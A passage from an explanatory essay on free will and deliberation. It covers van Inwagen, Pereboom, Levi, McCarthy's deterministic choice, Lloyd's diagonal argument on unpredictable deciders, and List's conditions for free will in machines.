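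Ruth could gain more control by searching her memory better, because that would leave less to chance. In an exchange on an AI mailing list, Mozes (1988), in *Free Will & Self-Awareness*, claimed that people can always control their thoughts by conscious effort. His opponent mentioned obsessives, whose thoughts keep returning however hard they try to get rid of them. Still, people have some influence over what occurs to them. If Ruth asked herself who else in the family had had back trouble, her chance of remembering might rise from 50% to 95%, and her average result from 9 to 9.9.

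Chance can be useful in a search, since a fixed order of questions may always miss the same thing. But a deterministic program that produces random-looking numbers would work as well as real chance.

### Believing that one's options are open

Even a determinist has to decide what to examine first, and some philosophers think she contradicts herself by deliberating about it. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) compares a person making a decision to someone hesitating at a fork in a road, and says that to have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one branch. He has also argued that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that she can do it. If Ruth is a determinist and thinks determinism rules out being able to do otherwise, she believes that only one of her options is possible, but on van Inwagen's view her deliberating would show that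 she also believes more than one is possible.

Van Inwagen supports the claim about deliberation with the case of someone in a room with two doors. She knows one is locked, but not which. She can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems she can't deliberate about which door to leave by.

Compatibilists reply that deliberation requires something weaker. According to Tomis Kapitan and Derk Pereboom, an option only has to be open as far as the agent knows. Ruth must not already be certain that she will have the scan or that she won't, and each option must, as far as she can tell, be consistent with everything she treats as settled. She can easily meet both conditions even if she is a determinist, because she doesn't know what the past and the laws of nature imply about this afternoon.

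Not knowing what she will do isn't quite enough, since the person in the room also doesn't know which door she will leave by. Pereboom adds that the agent must believe her deliberation would be effective, meaning that if she judged an option best, she would normally take it for that reason. Ruth believes this, but the person in the room doesn't, because a locked door stays locked whatever she decides. If determinism is true, the past determines Ruth's choice partly through her judgement about what to do, so her deliberation still affects what happens.

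This reply shows that a determinist can deliberate coherently, but it doesn't show that she is free. Pereboom himself is a sceptic about free will and thinks people can deliberate sensibly without it.

### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi, a philosopher and decision theorist, thought that an agent who is deliberating can't be certain which option she will choose, or even assign probabilities to her options.

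In one argument, Levi concludes that Ruth can use a theory of rational choice only if she doesn't take it for granted that she will choose rationally. If she knows the scan ranks first and is certain that she will do whatever ranks first, she is certain that she won't phone. For Levi, something she is certain she won't do is no longer one of her options. The scan is then her only option, and the advice to choose the best one gives her no guidance.

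Another argument is that the price Ruth will pay for a bet on her own choice doesn't measure how confident she was before the bet. If she is 90% confident that she will have the scan, she should be willing to pay up to 90p for a ticket worth £1 if she does. But holding the ticket gives her a new reason to have the scan.

The bets show only that such probabilities are hard to measure. Dipping a warm thermometer into a thimble of water changes the water's temperature, but the water already had one. The first argument applies only if Ruth is certain what she will do, and she could be 95% confident that she will have the scan while still wondering whether to phone. People also seem to face choices that they can predict. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says he dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends know this, yet he maintains that the choice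 is his each time. Levi could reply that List settled the matter years ago and no longer deliberates. But someone who has nearly made up her mind is still deliberating, and it would be strange if she couldn't say which way she was leaning.

Levi's claim, if true, would affect only the choice an agent is making now. To value the scan, Ruth had to predict which treatment she would choose after each result, and she could do so because she was not yet choosing a treatment. Once she began to choose one, Levi would have her set the prediction aside.

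### A machine that chooses

A deterministic machine can also treat several options as open. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) wrote that useful robots will need a kind of free will similar to ours, that designers will have to build it in, and that it comes in degrees. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, gives a definition of the most basic kind. One part of the system works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. Another part picks the action whose result the system prefers. If Result(a, s) is the situation that follows from doing a in situation s, then for two actions:

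Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

In his example, greedy John can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million. The theory John uses to compare these results doesn't imply that he will take either action. Adding his preferences and the rule for choosing makes the theory deterministic, and he takes the $2 million. So his options are open in the theory he uses to compare them, although his choice is determined. This openness is much like the kind Kapitan and Pereboom describe.

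McCarthy's test depends on how a system works inside. A chess program that compares the consequences of its moves has this kind of free will. A program that finds its moves in a table doesn't, even if it plays identically. An animal that reacts directly to what it sees doesn't have it either. To find out whether apes have it, McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape uses a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces down through six baffles to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. An ape that learned from 32 of them and then succeeded with the other 32, without more trial and error, would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

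By this standard, the robot that compared tests for gold, silver and copper before running any of them freely chose what to examine. The language model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained to begin its output with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long" probably didn't choose freely, if training only gave it a tendency to react to certain questions with certain tokens. McCarthy observes that practice often replaces comparison with automatic reaction, and that this is often an improvement. Suzy's knack of thinking of Jack first would then improve her thinking without making her freer in McCarthy's sense.

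McCarthy expected some readers to call this imitation free will. His definition leaves out praise and blame, which he thought needed more structure. The definition captures the difference between choosing and reacting, but an incompatibilist will say that greedy John still couldn't have taken the $1 million.

### Why a decider can't always foresee its decision

Levi thought that an agent can't predict her choice while she is making it. Lloyd, a physicist, derives a related limit from computer science that applies to outside observers as well as the agent. He considers deciders, systems that answer yes or no to a problem, and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate how they reach their answers. Suppose that each decider must answer within a time limit T, which depends on the length of the problem and of the decider's own description, and that failing to answer in time counts as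 no.

Number all the possible deciders and all the problems. A general predictor would be a program that takes any decider d and any problem k and works out d's answer, f(d, k). Suppose it could always do this within T. Then we could build a contrary decider, g, which gives problem k the opposite of decider k's answer:

g(k) = no if f(k, k) = yes, and yes if f(k, k) = no

The start of the list might look like this, with the answers that g reverses in bold:

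| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| g | no | yes | no |

Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also finishes within T and must be on the list, with some number n. Its answer to problem n is therefore f(n, n), the predictor's output for decider n on that problem. But we built g to give the opposite of f(n, n). This is a contradiction, so no general predictor always finishes within T. Any method that correctly predicts every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

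The result is stronger without a time limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish on that input. Lloyd adapts the proof to show that no general method can tell whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone what the decision will be.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. Ruth doesn't know what she will decide until she has thought it through, and in general she has no quicker way to find out. This also helps explain why a bounded agent can know that she is an evaluation-following agent and still have something to deliberate about. She knows that she will do whatever ranks first, but she doesn't yet know which option that is.

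Lloyd's diagonal argument shows only that every general method for predicting decisions is slow on some of them. He sometimes suggests more, as when he writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do on average. But the proof is compatible with particular people being easy to predict. Lloyd himself used to spend a long time studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

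Lloyd also proposes four questions that a system can ask itself. Does it make decisions? Does it make them by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can it model its own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly? Can it predict its own decisions? A system that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it can't model itself, while Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system passes. The test concerns only the belief in free will, and Lloyd leaves readers to decide whether the unpredictability is a real feature of freedom or the source of an illusion.

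Krumm and Müller (2021) argue in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that the speed of prediction can't matter to freedom. They imagine scanning the flat of a cook called John one evening and locking the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. In the morning John thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer gets the same result. If it finishes before breakfast, we could show John the prediction in advance, but if it finishes later, we could only show him afterwards that it was right. It would be odd if John were free in one case and not the other.

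Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts and feelings about his wife to get the answer. If every successful simulation must reproduce them, then those thoughts are the source of his decision wherever they occur. They conjecture that this is true of most computations but haven't proved it. Even a proof would show only that John's thoughts were necessary for the omelette, which a sceptic about free will can accept.

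### Three conditions for free will in a machine

List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability at all. He proposes three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** those states make the difference to what it does.

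A system has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions. We find out whether it does by asking whether we have good reason to explain its behaviour in these terms. List takes such an explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities, not as a convenient description that makes it free.

A program that ranks Test X and Test Y from the earlier example runs Y first. It has something like beliefs, in its probabilities and costs, and something like desires, in the payoffs it maximises. It also seems to have control. If it represented X as costing 10 instead of 15, X's net gain would be 10, more than Y's 8, and it would run X first. If we moved it to different hardware with the same estimates, it would still run Y first. The estimates and payoffs therefore make the difference to what it does.

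Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a deterministic program. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of every bit in the machine leaves only one possible next step. A broader description, such as "it is choosing which test to run", fits many different states of the machine, some of which lead to test X and others to test Y. So both tests are possible at the level where we describe the program as an agent.

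This works only if the broader description leaves out the ranking. But the program's estimates and payoffs also belong in the agent-level description, and once we include them, every state that fits the description leads to Y. List's conditions are in tension for an agent that follows its evaluation, because the more reliably the evaluation controls what the agent does, the fewer alternatives the agent has, given that evaluation.

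List could answer that an explanation in terms of choice starts with the options and only then brings in the evaluation that selects one. He says something similar about Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values. Likewise, the program could have run X, but not while ranking Y higher. Van Inwagen would deny that this is a real ability, because if Luther had no choice about his values or about acting on them, he had no choice about recanting.

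List attributes free will to a system only when explaining its behaviour in terms of choice is clearly better than explaining it without. He therefore denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers, which we can explain just as well without mentioning choice. A short program that compares two sums would also fail this test, though McCarthy would attribute free will to it. A large system that chose among thousands of possible inquiries might pass, if nobody could make sense of its behaviour without mentioning what it was trying to find out.

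It may also matter who starts the inquiry. Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, and critics infer that they don't act on their own. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. If so, a program that ranks inquiries only on request could choose freely among them, even if it never starts one itself.

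### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic about free will can grant that the program has goals, compares its options and acts on the result, but still deny that the choice is up to the program. Her reason is that somebody else supplied the payoffs and the rule for comparing them, and the choice followed from these by calculation. The sceptic thinks the same about Ruth, whose values came from her genes and upbringing. This is close to Strawson's demand that a responsible agent have made herself what she is.

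List's answer is that ordinary practice doesn't require people to have controlled everything that formed their character. A court deciding whether someone acted freely asks whether he was in possession of his faculties or sleepwalking. Economists, historians and political scientists also explain behaviour by assuming that people choose. If free will required more than ordinary practice does, the concept would be useless for drawing such distinctions.

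The sceptic can accept the distinctions and still reject the conclusion. A program that runs Y because it ranked Y first differs from one that runs Y because of a hardware fault, and the difference matters because we can fix the first by correcting the ranking and the second by replacing the part. Neither remedy requires that the program could have done otherwise in van Inwagen's sense, or that it deserves anything for what it did.

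The two are closer on desert than they seem. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. Suppose a medical program skips a check on a dose because it ranked the check too low, and a patient dies. Even if the program met all three of List's conditions for free will, his account wouldn't by itself allow us to blame it.
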